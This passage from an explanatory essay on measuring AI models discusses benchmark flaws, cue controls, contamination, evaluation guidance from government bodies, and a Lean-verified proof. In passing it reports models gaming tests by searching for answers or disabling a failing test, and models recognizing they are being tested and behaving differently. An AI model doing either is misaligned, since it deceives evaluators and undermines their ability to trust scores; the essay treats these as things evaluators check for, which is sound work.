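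*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detail. The network is a group of government bodies, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The document recommends that evaluators define precisely what they want to measure, inspect test items by hand where possible, consider whether models have trained on the test, and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample. It also recommends reading records of the model's work for shortcuts, such as searching for the answers online or disabling a failing test.

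The document doesn't specifically recommend zero-signal runs or cue-matched controls. It is for evaluators who use existing benchmarks and doesn't cover building new ones. But an evaluator can easily run someone else's image benchmark without the images.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to evaluations that are accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. The code gives controlling for confounding variables and reducing spurious correlations as examples of how to show accuracy in the test setting, but a company could meet the standard in other ways.

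NIST is also starting to test models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that process images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This should prevent models from remembering the answers, but they could still use cues in the wording of a new question, so these tests need zero-signal runs too. Another NIST draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), gives organizations a four-stage method for designing assessments around their own needs, which could bring tests closer to the work people want AI to do.

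### Can anyone remove every cue?

Benchmark writers probably can't remove every wrong cue. In *Competency Problems* (2021), Matt Gardner and colleagues argue that no single word should predict the answer in a test of language understanding, but that item writers' habits make this very hard to achieve. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky argue that even achieving this would not be enough, because stronger models exploit ever weaker correlations. They also warn that a perfectly balanced dataset could leave out common sense and world knowledge, which a model ought to use.

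Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether an answer contains a negation, can combine in 1,024 ways, so a benchmark of 1,000 questions can't include an example of every combination. A filter based on one model also may not work for the next, as happened with GPT-5.6 on the exam for Ukrainian judges.

Designers can still measure how well current models score without the target information, publish that result beside the ordinary score, and repeat the test with each new generation. Pairs of items, like Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments, offer more lasting protection, although a model could still use cues in the parts that differ.

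### Does it matter if the ranking is right?

If a cue adds three points to every score, the order stays the same, so someone who only wants to choose the better of two models may not care that both scores are too high. In the invented example, though, the cue adds about three points to model A's score and one to model B's, and that difference accounts for half of A's original lead.

Real rankings sometimes survive a correction, as on TruthfulQA, and sometimes don't, as on Li and colleagues' questions with hidden constraints.

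A plausible ranking of models is also weak evidence that a benchmark measures the right ability. In Kearns's data, the average rank correlation between different groups of questions was 0.64. A test of sarcasm could therefore put many models in roughly the right order for logic, because strong models tend to do well at both.

For other decisions, a model's absolute performance matters. A hospital needs to know whether a model reads X-rays well enough to use, and even the best of five models may not. Bean and colleagues note that models did significantly worse on new questions like those in GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics, probably because they had seen some of the originals in training. Even if the drop were the same for every model, anyone who relied on the original scores would overestimate how well the models could solve new problems.

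### The cost in money and questions

A zero-signal run doesn't need the whole benchmark. With 200 of the invented questions, model A's score of 34% would be about three standard errors above chance. Cue-matched controls and criterion tests take much more work, because people have to rewrite items or judge the results. The International Network recognizes that many evaluators have limited resources, and says the question of which steps they should prioritize is still open.

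If a filter for flawed questions removes three-quarters of a benchmark, the margin of error on the score roughly doubles, and the remaining questions may cover a narrower range of skills. Adding a mirrored version of each question avoids these problems but takes more work. Bean and colleagues note that a small, carefully designed dataset can be more valid than a larger one and cheaper to run. For a benchmark that will influence expensive decisions, a few hundred good pairs are probably a better use of resources than thousands of unchecked questions.

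### Where the comparison with touch breaks down

The known spacing of receptive fields in the skin makes some touch scores immediately suspicious. AI has no known physical limit of this kind, so a surprisingly high score may mean that a benchmark is flawed or that the model is better than people expected. Surprise alone is therefore a poor reason to reject the score. A zero-signal run provides a firmer limit, because no model can see a chart it hasn't received.

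AI models can also train on a benchmark's questions, its answers and online discussions of both, whereas reading about the two-point test doesn't train a person's sense of touch. The same test can therefore become less valid with each generation of models. But researchers can run the same model thousands of times without tiring it and erase its memory between trials, which Tawney could not do with his observers.

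Some models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. In that case, the non-target cue reveals the test rather than the answer, and the score may be a poor guide to what the model does in ordinary use. The International Network advises evaluators to report any signs in a model's output that it recognized the test. It warns that a model may do so without mentioning it, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is still an open research problem. Evaluators can check whether recognition affects scores by giving the model the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test.

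### Results that need no separate criterion

For some tasks, checking the result is enough. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and Mathlib is its shared library of mathematics.

The communities checked four things. Experts had carefully reviewed the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the proof's 17 million lines of code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. These checkers worked on an exported copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

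Without these steps, someone could have received credit for proving a slightly different statement or for exploiting a flaw in the checker. The tests in SWE-bench give much weaker assurance, because they cover a limited set of cases and can miss faults in others.

The certificate covers one theorem. To find out how often an AI model can prove others, someone would have to choose a set of problems in advance and count the failures as well as the successes.
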